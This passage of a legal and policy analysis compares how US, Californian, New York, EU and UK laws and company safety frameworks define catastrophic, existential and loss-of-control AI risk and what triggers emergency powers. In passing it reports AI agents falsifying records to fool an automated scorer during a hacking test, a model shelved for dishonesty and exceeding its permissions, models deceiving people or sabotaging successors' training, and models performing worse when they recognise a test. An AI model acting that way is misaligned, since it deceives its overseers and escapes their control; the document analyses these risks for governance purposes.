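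Nuclear engineers have had more success estimating the probability of rare disasters. A 1975 US study of reactor safety broke a possible meltdown into smaller failures, estimated the chance of each, and combined them. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain why this method is difficult to copy for AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways nobody has thought of, and its mistakes may not be visible.

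Their paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts and compares two approaches. One estimates the likelihood and harm of particular scenarios, much as Carpenter and colleagues suggest. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Analysts can update the network after a new test or incident. If a model unexpectedly passed a hacking test, for example, they would raise the probability of every later stage that depended on hacking. This improves on multiplying the probabilities of a fixed list of steps, but many of the numbers still come from experts, who find it hard to supply reliable ones.

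The experts at the workshop did not settle how to structure a risk model, how many kinds of risk it should cover, how to combine different sorts of evidence, how to tell whether its results are right, or who should build and maintain it. The EU's code of practice already calls for developers of the most advanced AI models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define the term and that experts have not agreed on what it means. Two companies could therefore both comply with the code and produce figures that nobody could compare.

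### What a law can do with these numbers

The estimates are good enough for setting priorities. A legislature that must divide money between AI safety, pandemics and nuclear weapons needs only a rough comparison, and can correct a mistake in the next budget. Among the groups in the table, only the superforecasters put the risk of extinction or something similar below 1 per cent, and even their estimate of 0.38 per cent is high for an event that would kill almost everyone. That is enough to justify spending on research, inspections and emergency planning. LEAP's comparison of slow and rapid progress also gives regulators a reason to do more if AI progress speeds up, whichever estimate they start from.

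A probability estimate can also help an agency decide what to investigate. If most of the estimated risk came from one step, such as a developer giving its system access to outside networks, inspectors could begin there. The agency should publish its assumptions with the estimate so that others can find out which assumptions affect it most.

A probability is much weaker as proof that a danger is imminent. Carlsmith's 5 per cent covered the 49 years to 2070. Spread evenly, that is about 0.1 per cent a year. The real risk would not be spread evenly, but the calculation does not show which years would be dangerous. The estimate also covers every AI system that anyone might build. An official who wants to shut down one company's model next week needs information about that model, which the average opinion of AI researchers does not provide.

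A clause that set a numerical trigger would also leave the outcome to whoever chose the experts. For example, a law might let a government act once the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 exceeded 1 per cent. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament would have said that this condition was already met, the superforecasters would have disagreed, and a court would have had no way to decide between them. The choice of 1 per cent would also need defending, because how much risk to accept in return for the benefits of AI is a political question. Forecasts belong in a law's statement of purpose, to explain why the legislature created the power, and the conditions for using it should be facts that an inspector can check.

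## Choosing a legal category for the threat

Legislators have variously described the danger from advanced AI as existential risk, catastrophic risk, systemic risk, loss of control or superintelligence. These terms cover very different events. In US federal law, an existential risk is one that could end the human species. In California, a risk can be catastrophic if it would seriously injure 51 people. The choice of term determines which events a law covers and how much an official must prove before using it.

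### Extinction in US federal law

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022, less than a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act, now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It sets no minimum probability and does not name AI, but its examples of threats include "emerging technologies" alongside pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes.

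A drafter who borrows from the Act has to copy the right phrase, because the Act also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats". This combined term covers anything that might destroy critical infrastructure or significantly harm civilisation, so a threat can meet the definition without endangering human survival.

The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. Under the U.S. Code, each report must include expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years, a list of threats that includes very unlikely ones, and recommendations for new laws. The government must also plan how to feed, shelter and protect civilians in a disaster, and test the plan in an exercise. But the planning duty applies to "catastrophic incidents", meaning disasters that cause extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area, so the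 possibility of extinction affects only what goes into the reports.

Under its rules of construction, in section 825 of the U.S. Code, the Act grants no emergency power. The Secretary gains no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports, and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency keeps the disaster powers the office already had. If a report concluded that a particular AI system threatened human survival, nobody could use this Act to stop that system. Congress did ask for advice on what additional powers agencies might need, so it left that question to a later law.

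Researchers at RAND prepared the first assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which appeared in October 2024. They treated AI as one of six hazards and described it largely as something that could worsen other catastrophes, including nuclear war and pandemics. They also warned that AI could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might lead to human disempowerment. Under the Act, disempowerment that left people alive would have to count as a global catastrophic risk, the category for serious setbacks to civilisation, rather than as an existential risk.

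The next report is due around the end of 2033 under the Act's timetable. That is a long wait in a field where researchers' forecasts have proved badly wrong within three years.

### The categories side by side

The laws that put duties on AI companies use other terms. The central term in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law on September 29, 2025, is "catastrophic risk" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its final version replaces the one the legislature first passed, and parts of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeat California's findings almost word for word.

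The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the category "systemic risk". Its code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, lists loss of control as one of four such risks, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Several bills go further. On the day that SB 53 became law, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which defines both loss of control and superintelligence. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, as reported in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel and the campaign group ControlAI put forward a British bill with the same aim, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’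 AI*. Neither ban is likely to pass, because Republicans control Congress and British bills of this type rarely become law without government support.

| Text and term | Threshold | Cause required | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act: existential risk | Possible human extinction | Any | Reports to Congress every ten years |
| California's SB 53: catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | A frontier model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control | Developers report serious incidents; the largest also publish and follow a safety framework |
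| New York's RAISE Act, as amended: catastrophic risk | The same figures | Much the same | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Significant impact on the EU market through a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, rights or society; no death toll | The high-impact capabilities of a general-purpose model | Developers must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
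| EU code of practice: loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Misalignment, deception, self-replication and similar behaviour | Companies that sign assess and reduce the risk |
| S. 2938 (bill): loss-of-control scenario | An AI system breaks its instructions or rules, or exceeds its intended scope; no harm needed | AI | Government testers estimate how likely it is |
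| S. 2938 (bill): artificial superintelligence | Long autonomous work, performance at or above human level in most domains, and a potential to modify itself and escape control | AI | Officials study the prospect and propose responses, possibly including nationalisation |
| Sanders–Casar bill: artificial superintelligence | Better than people in most domains, or able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | AI | A permanent ban, with up to 20 years in prison |
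| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Able to do serious damage to UK security by displacing or disabling human authorities | AI | A ban on development, with new criminal offences |

Some of these would stop AI development by ordinary law, but none is an emergency power. The AI Kill Switch Act and a proposed UK amendment deal directly with emergency orders.

### Outcome, conduct or capability

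A legal category can describe a harmful outcome, an AI system's behavior, or its capabilities. The law exists to prevent harmful outcomes, and a drafter can describe them without knowing how AI might fail. But an official applying such a category must either wait for the outcome or forecast it. SB 53 relies on a forecast because it covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of the listed harms, and it sets no numerical threshold for either term.

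SB 53 also limits the outcomes it covers by requiring that the developer's work on the model "materially contribute" to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that New York's original RAISE Act set a stricter test, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. California's wording suits AI better. If a terrorist used a model to help make a pathogen, the terrorist would still have done much of the work, and under New York's test the developer could argue that the attack was not a probable consequence of releasing the model.

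Conduct is easier to prove than a forecast because it leaves records, and most governments prefer to regulate it. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions without a leading AI developer. Prohibitions covered what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. The drawback, they argue, is that regulators can't enforce such rules until harm has occurred.

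The attack on Hugging Face shows how much depends on the wording. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a frontier model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and there is no evidence so far of a billion dollars in damage. The attack could still qualify under a clause on models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring. That clause excludes tests designed to elicit such deception, and it requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either side, because OpenAI's agents falsified records during a test, but it was a test of hacking and they were trying to deceive an automated scorer.

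New York's final version has the same injury requirement, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, omits it. The draft keeps California's figures for catastrophic risk but counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, so the Hugging Face attack would probably qualify. Omitting the injury requirement is better for a reporting duty, because a regulator learns most from failures that have not yet hurt anyone.

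S. 2938 defines the threat much more broadly. Its loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A shop's chatbot that offered a customer an unauthorised discount would meet this definition. The breadth does little harm in S. 2938 itself, because the definition is mainly a guide for government testers. If a drafter copied the same words into a shutdown clause, an official could use that clause against almost any AI product.

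#### Defining what a system can do

A law based on capability can apply before anything has gone wrong, which is a major advantage when a threat may allow no second chance. Both American definitions of superintelligence use this approach, but they combine their conditions differently. S. 2938 requires a system to have all three listed characteristics, or to be easy to modify so that it has them, while the Sanders–Casar bill requires only one of two. Under that bill, a system that outperformed people in most domains would be illegal even if its developer could show that it was safe.

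"Better than people" is also ambiguous. The comparison could be with an average person or with the best expert in each field, and the result depends on how human work is divided into domains. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by the bill's sponsors, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) reports that the bill they introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The earlier wording could arguably have banned products already on sale.

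The bill's other test is whether an AI can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what people fear but much harder to apply, because no laboratory can safely let a model try. Testers would have to infer the answer from component abilities, perhaps using RAND's list of what an AI would need to cause extinction.

The sponsors partly address this with a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Testers can look for all of these today. But Casar presented the list as part of the ban, and leading models have already deceived people in tests, so the ban, read literally, could cover much of the current industry. The list would work better as a set of warning signs that oblige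 a developer to stop and let inspectors in.

Because capability is hard to measure, most of these laws also use the amount of computing used in training as a substitute. SB 53, S. 2938 and the House draft apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities above 10^25 operations, a tenth as many, and the Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems that reach 10^25. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, so it knows in advance whether the law applies. But that number doesn't measure what the model learned, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

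A law that sets a fixed number therefore needs a way to update it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027. S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. That requirement would stop an official from widening the law alone, but it could also leave an outdated number in force for years.

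### A fixed toll or a share of humanity

A fixed toll is simple to apply, and a low figure makes developers look for problems long before a threat to humanity exists. But the number is somewhat arbitrary. One analysis by a committee of the California State Assembly gives the toll in an earlier version of SB 53 as more than 100 people, a later analysis gives it as more than 50, and a legislature could reasonably defend either figure.

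The resulting category also has a very low threshold. A single plane crash can kill more than 50 people, and SB 53 counts serious injuries the same as deaths. This threshold is acceptable when a developer only has to assess a risk and publish its plans for dealing with it, but it would be a poor basis for taking a product away from millions of users. LEAP's experts thought an AI disaster of roughly this size more likely than not by 2050, so a power to withdraw products at this threshold could be used almost routinely.

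The same category leaves out some of the gravest cases. SB 53 requires the harm to come from a single incident, which excludes gradual disempowerment and most of Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. An AI system that copied itself onto thousands of servers that nobody could find might hurt no one for months. In a comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act that Schwab and colleagues discuss, Gomez and colleagues found that a regulator could not count related incidents together if each fell below the threshold. They also found no duty to report near misses and no way to escalate a case on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible.

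A threshold set as a share of humanity would fit the philosophers' idea better. Forecasters often use a tenth of the world's population, now about 800 million people, or some 16 million times California's figure. None of these laws uses such a share, presumably because no official could observe a loss on that scale in time to prevent it. The law would have to depend entirely on forecasts, which differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

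Irreversibility is probably a better test for the gravest cases than a higher death toll. An inspector can often establish whether a developer can still shut a system down and whether it knows where every copy is running. These facts distinguish a failure that people can correct from one that may get worse while they debate it, though they do not prove that humanity is in danger.

### Extinction alone, or disempowerment too

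A law limited to extinction would be hard to abuse because the word has a clear meaning, and an official would struggle to stretch it to include an unpopular company. But RAND's findings suggest that such a law would almost never apply. It also would not cover permanent disempowerment.

Adding disempowerment closes that gap but brings in a word with no settled legal meaning. People already say that employers, governments and social media companies disempower them. The Sanders–Casar definition covers the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The sponsors' early summary gave overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example. "Overthrowing" is fairly clear, but opponents of almost any political movement could accuse it of "undermining" the government.

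The British bill is more practical. It covers systems able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" in their work. A court can identify an authority, such as a police force or an electricity regulator, and ask whether a system could stop it from doing its job. The definition is still broad, since a good hacking tool might circumvent a regulator, but the bill narrows it by requiring that the system be able to seriously damage national security. The definition would also miss a society in which every authority kept its formal powers but relied on AI for every decision.

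S. 2938 comes closest to covering that slower process. Its list of adverse AI incidents includes a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Because "and" joins the three, a court might require all of them at once. "Incident" is also an odd word for a process that could take decades and have no single cause. The indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose would suit the process better, and tracking them is a job for a statistics office rather than an emergency official.

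SB 53 has a different gap, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The exclusion keeps California from regulating national defence, but it could also cover the early steps of an AI-enabled coup by a head of state, which may well be lawful. A federal law does not need the exclusion for that reason, but the House draft repeats it.

Some texts use "existential" without defining it. S. 2938, for example, would have officials assess "existential threats to humanity," and the definition in the 2022 Act applies only to that Act. US courts often give undefined words their ordinary meaning, but that meaning is not obvious here because people also speak of existential threats to a company or a country. The legal scholars Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter have studied what ordinary readers take "existential risk" to mean, and a judge might use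 evidence of that kind. A drafter can avoid the problem by defining the term.

### AI alone, or any cause

The 2022 Act covers any cause of extinction, so it has not gone out of date. Congress did not have to predict which technology would worry people in 2026, and RAND could treat AI as an "emerging technology" without an amendment. A general category also suits disasters with more than one cause. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, doctors and emergency planners would mostly need to respond to the pathogen.

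But a law about every threat places duties on nobody in particular. A government can order its own officials to study asteroids and AI in the same report, but an order to let inspectors in is useful only if it specifies who must comply. Schwab and colleagues found a similar problem in laws that governments have adapted from other purposes. Three-quarters of the binding instruments they studied did not define general-purpose AI. The duties usually fell on companies that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, because regulators already supervised them. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

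Naming AI in a law lets a legislature regulate the developer, who knows most about the system and can change it. But the law must then define AI, and each definition leaves something out. California's SB 53 applies to models above its computing threshold, and some of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller or less advanced models might eventually pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

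The case for naming AI is stronger when a law grants power to act against an AI system, because measures such as cutting off a data centre or stopping a training run would not help against a supervolcano. A general category remains useful for planning, because survivors would need food and shelter whatever caused the disaster.

### Whether naming extinction leads only to reports

Of the enacted laws discussed here, the only one that defines existential risk results in reports, while those that regulate companies use lower thresholds or, in the EU's case, no death toll. The bill S. 2938 contains the same division. Its duty to take part in government testing depends on the 10^26 figure, and a developer that refused, or released a model without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day. Existential threats appear only among the subjects that officials would study for Congress.

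The Sanders–Casar bill is an exception to this pattern because it uses humanity's destruction to define a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Another bill, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, is a partial exception. It would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law, and would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect humanity from existential risks. An official applying the export rule would have to examine another country's laws, but would not have to show that extinction was likely.

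These exceptions are only bills, and the sample is small. The 2022 Act is also about disaster planning, so legislators might have granted no new powers under any definition. The pattern does not prove that the word "extinction" makes legislators cautious.

Lower thresholds do not bring strong powers either. SB 53 requires developers to publish documents, report incidents within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it does not let the state halt a model. The Sanders–Casar ban, the strongest measure in any of these American texts, depends on what a system can do, regardless of how few people it has harmed. The same bill would also pause work on advanced AI, based on the amount of computing and without any finding of danger, until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written its rules.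 Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

The difference between these laws is better explained by what someone has to prove. Legislators attach duties to facts that an official can check, such as the amount of computing, a company's revenue or an injury. They mention extinction where nobody has to prove that it is coming. SB 53 follows this approach even though it sets a lower threshold of harm. Whether a developer must write a safety framework depends on its size and computing, while the definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what the framework must cover.

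A drafter can use the same division to include the gravest dangers without having to prove they are real. The law could require every developer above a certain size to assess whether its systems might cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and to give the results to a regulator. A power to stop a system needs a narrower category, and bounded loss of control is the most promising candidate because it involves conduct that investigators can document. The wording of the EU's code is a good starting point, but a drafter would have to add a requirement of serious potential harm to exclude minor cases, such as a chatbot offering an unauthorised discount.

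## How AI companies' charters and safety frameworks classify the risk

AI companies began writing rules for dangerous systems several years before California passed SB 53. OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, and Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023. SB 53 gives these texts some legal force by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, though the developers decide much of what it contains.

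### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity and promised to avoid enabling uses of AGI that would harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.

OpenAI's Charter does not mention extinction. The main risk it describes is a race late in AGI development that leaves no time for safety precautions. To reduce that risk, OpenAI said it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

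The promise in OpenAI's Charter is incomplete as an emergency clause. It relies on a forecast as evidence, and experts disagree widely about such forecasts. The Charter also does not specify who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, so OpenAI would be judging its own competitor, and no outsider could enforce the promise.

It is doubtful that OpenAI's promise to step aside still stands. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, but in April its chief executive, Sam Altman, had published five new principles that omit the promise. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, and OpenAI (2026) said in a June policy agenda that the five principles guide its work. The nearest equivalent is in *Our principles*, where Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before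 going further. This is a prediction, and he does not say what would trigger such cooperation. Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why the principles change, but did not explain why the promise to step aside was missing.

### What the frameworks measure

The safety frameworks are more specific than the charters. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the leading developers agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds set by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The table uses OpenAI's wording from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and Anthropic's from July 2026.

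| Danger | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | *High*: helps novices create known threats. *Critical*: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the engineering itself | Helps people with basic technical training make and use such weapons; at a second threshold, replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
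| Cyberattacks | *High*: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. *Critical*: does so against many of the best-defended systems without human help | No threshold | Helps with major attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Progress about five times faster than before for several months | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | Substantially faster progress |

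OpenAI mostly defines its risk thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines them by how much harm the model's help would add. A model's abilities are easier to test than the harm it would add, but the added harm is what matters to the public. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold for hacking without crossing Google DeepMind's.

None of these thresholds requires anyone to show that humanity might not survive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does include existential risk, using "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deliberately avoids any statutory definition in this policy and addresses SB 53 in separate documents. It therefore uses the term in two senses, and the statutory one starts at 51 serious injuries.

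Anthropic has a further threshold for misaligned systems. It applies when people rely heavily on an AI system that has access to sensitive assets and some capacity for deception, so that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that "irreversibly and substantially" raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a system could interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety. Such interference resembles the hidden operation Cotra feared after the attack on Hugging Face. By including irreversibility, the definition usefully covers an act that has not yet hurt anyone but that people could not undo.

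Anthropic also considers misuse by insiders. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that every developer restrict its own staff, including the chief executive, so that none of them could use the system to cause a catastrophe. This would make it harder for a company's leaders to use its AI to seize power.

### What a company must do after crossing a threshold

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

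OpenAI first applied the Critical level in early August 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused some work and slowed the model's development, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this early evidence, along with the attack on Hugging Face, as a sign of growing risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company had also begun to rewrite the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs.

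On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the company's highest, and described stronger safeguards for its release. Meeting the threshold therefore delayed the project but did not end it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month because the model was dishonest and tended to exceed its permissions, traits that a hacking threshold does not measure.

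OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has since argued for an earlier check, requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI is still working on a framework for this.

In the Astra case, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the danger. It had done the same in 2025, when it treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk without "definitive evidence", and Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4. This low standard of proof makes sense for a company restricting its own product, but it would be much harder to justify in a government order, because officials who knew very little about a model could almost always claim they could not rule out a danger.

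#### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy would have required Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

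Version 3.0 replaced this approach in February 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others kept going, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

Anthropic's current policy requires a delay in two situations, both involving models able to automate AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. It must also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. In a close race against a careless rival, which may be the most dangerous case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider"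 pausing.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to go ahead, based on a risk report that the company publishes every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, see the report afterwards. But going ahead requires their approval if the case for it depends largely on the risks that other developers already create. This rule is sensible because every developer in a race could use the same excuse.

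The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's argument about careless rivals may be right, but it already had rivals when it made the original promise.

### Deriving a common threshold from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that outsiders could check and that every company would share. For misuse, they start with the expected yearly harm from each kind of attack:

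E[H] = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm when one does. The extra harm from AI is the difference between the results with and without it, added up over all kinds of attack:

ΔE[H] = Σ (E[H with AI] − E[H without AI])

The last step adjusts for how widely the developer releases the model. Public access through the internet counts as 1, and access limited to vetted customers counts as less than 1. A model that anyone can download may count as more than 1, because users can remove its safeguards.

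Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, a tenth succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raised the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to a fifth, the harm would rise by $200 million to $300 million. If restricting access cut exposure to 5 per cent, AI would add $10 million instead of $200 million.

Public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add an estimated $68 billion a year to existing cybercrime losses of roughly $500 billion. To keep the addition below $1 billion, a figure taken from SB 53, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of the public level.

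These estimates are very uncertain. Existing losses could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, many of the other inputs are the researchers' own guesses, and the calculation ignores how AI helps defenders. The comparison with SB 53 is also inexact, because the California law counts the damage from a single incident, while most of the $68 billion comes from many small crimes such as email fraud.

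The proposed trigger does not depend on these figures. It would require stronger safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network within a fixed computing budget. No model before 2026 had done so. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six, so a shared trigger would have applied to both. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, but Anthropic's policy required nothing comparable for Mythos Preview because it had no hacking threshold.

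The proposal's statistical rule would let one lucky run decide the result, which it is meant to prevent. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the method the proposal specifies, a single success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent. Requiring a minimum number of successes would work better.

The method produced no usable threshold for biological weapons, because sophisticated modern attacks are too rare for anyone to check the estimates against experience. Anthropic's trials illustrate the difficulty. People scored 1.82 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as well with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Testers then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small, and a model might also perform worse if it recognised it was being tested.

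The proposed trigger for AI research is progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months. By the time anyone could confirm this, the field would have made at least fifteen months' worth of ordinary progress. The measure is useful for recognising an acceleration, but a regulator trying to prevent one would need an earlier warning.

### Rules that their authors can rewrite

Company rules have the advantage of speed. OpenAI slowed Astra on preliminary evidence from its own tests, long before a legislature could have acted. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if progress was unsatisfactory in January (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company's shares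 rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors therefore do not always punish caution, although six weeks is a short delay.

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026. The old version covered models that could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The company had acknowledged in April that, taken at face value, many models already did this. The new version requires greater capability, since a model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists. But it lowers the potential harm required, from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level.

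The new wording is clearer and probably better, but Anthropic changed the test after its models had arguably passed the old one, and no regulator had to approve the change. Anthropic can still weaken the policy openly, though its own rules make it difficult to do so secretly. The board must approve changes after consulting the Trust, the company publishes a record of them, and at least 200 employees see each risk report in full. An outside reviewer also checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures.

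OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years and eventually removed the word "safely" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). SB 53 offers little protection against such changes. It penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but a developer that expects to break a rule can rewrite it first.

Not every framework includes a duty to stop. In a 2025 METR count of twelve company policies, cited by Anterola and colleagues, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

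All three leading companies also link their safety measures to what their rivals do. OpenAI considers how much risk its model adds to what others already create, Anthropic sets two conditions for delay, and Google DeepMind warns that its measures will protect society only if other developers take similar ones. The commitments are therefore likely to be weakest in a close race, which OpenAI's Charter was meant to prevent.

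A law that bound every developer would largely remove this problem within one country. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The essay's outline does not specify what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion. A legislature could make such promises more reliable by adopting thresholds that the companies already test for and requiring an independent body to approve any weakening of them.

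## Writing a trigger for emergency powers, with four test cases

A company can hold back its own model without permission, just because it cannot rule out a danger. But a government that wants to switch off someone else's model needs a trigger, meaning the facts that an official must establish before using the power. In 2026, two members of the US Congress proposed a trigger in the AI Kill Switch Act, and a group of British MPs proposed one for "last-resort powers" in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Both texts are detailed enough to test on particular cases.

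### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

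The power applies to "covered entities". An entity is covered if it operates a covered technology or a system that incorporates one, gives third parties access through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices. Anyone who provides such a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

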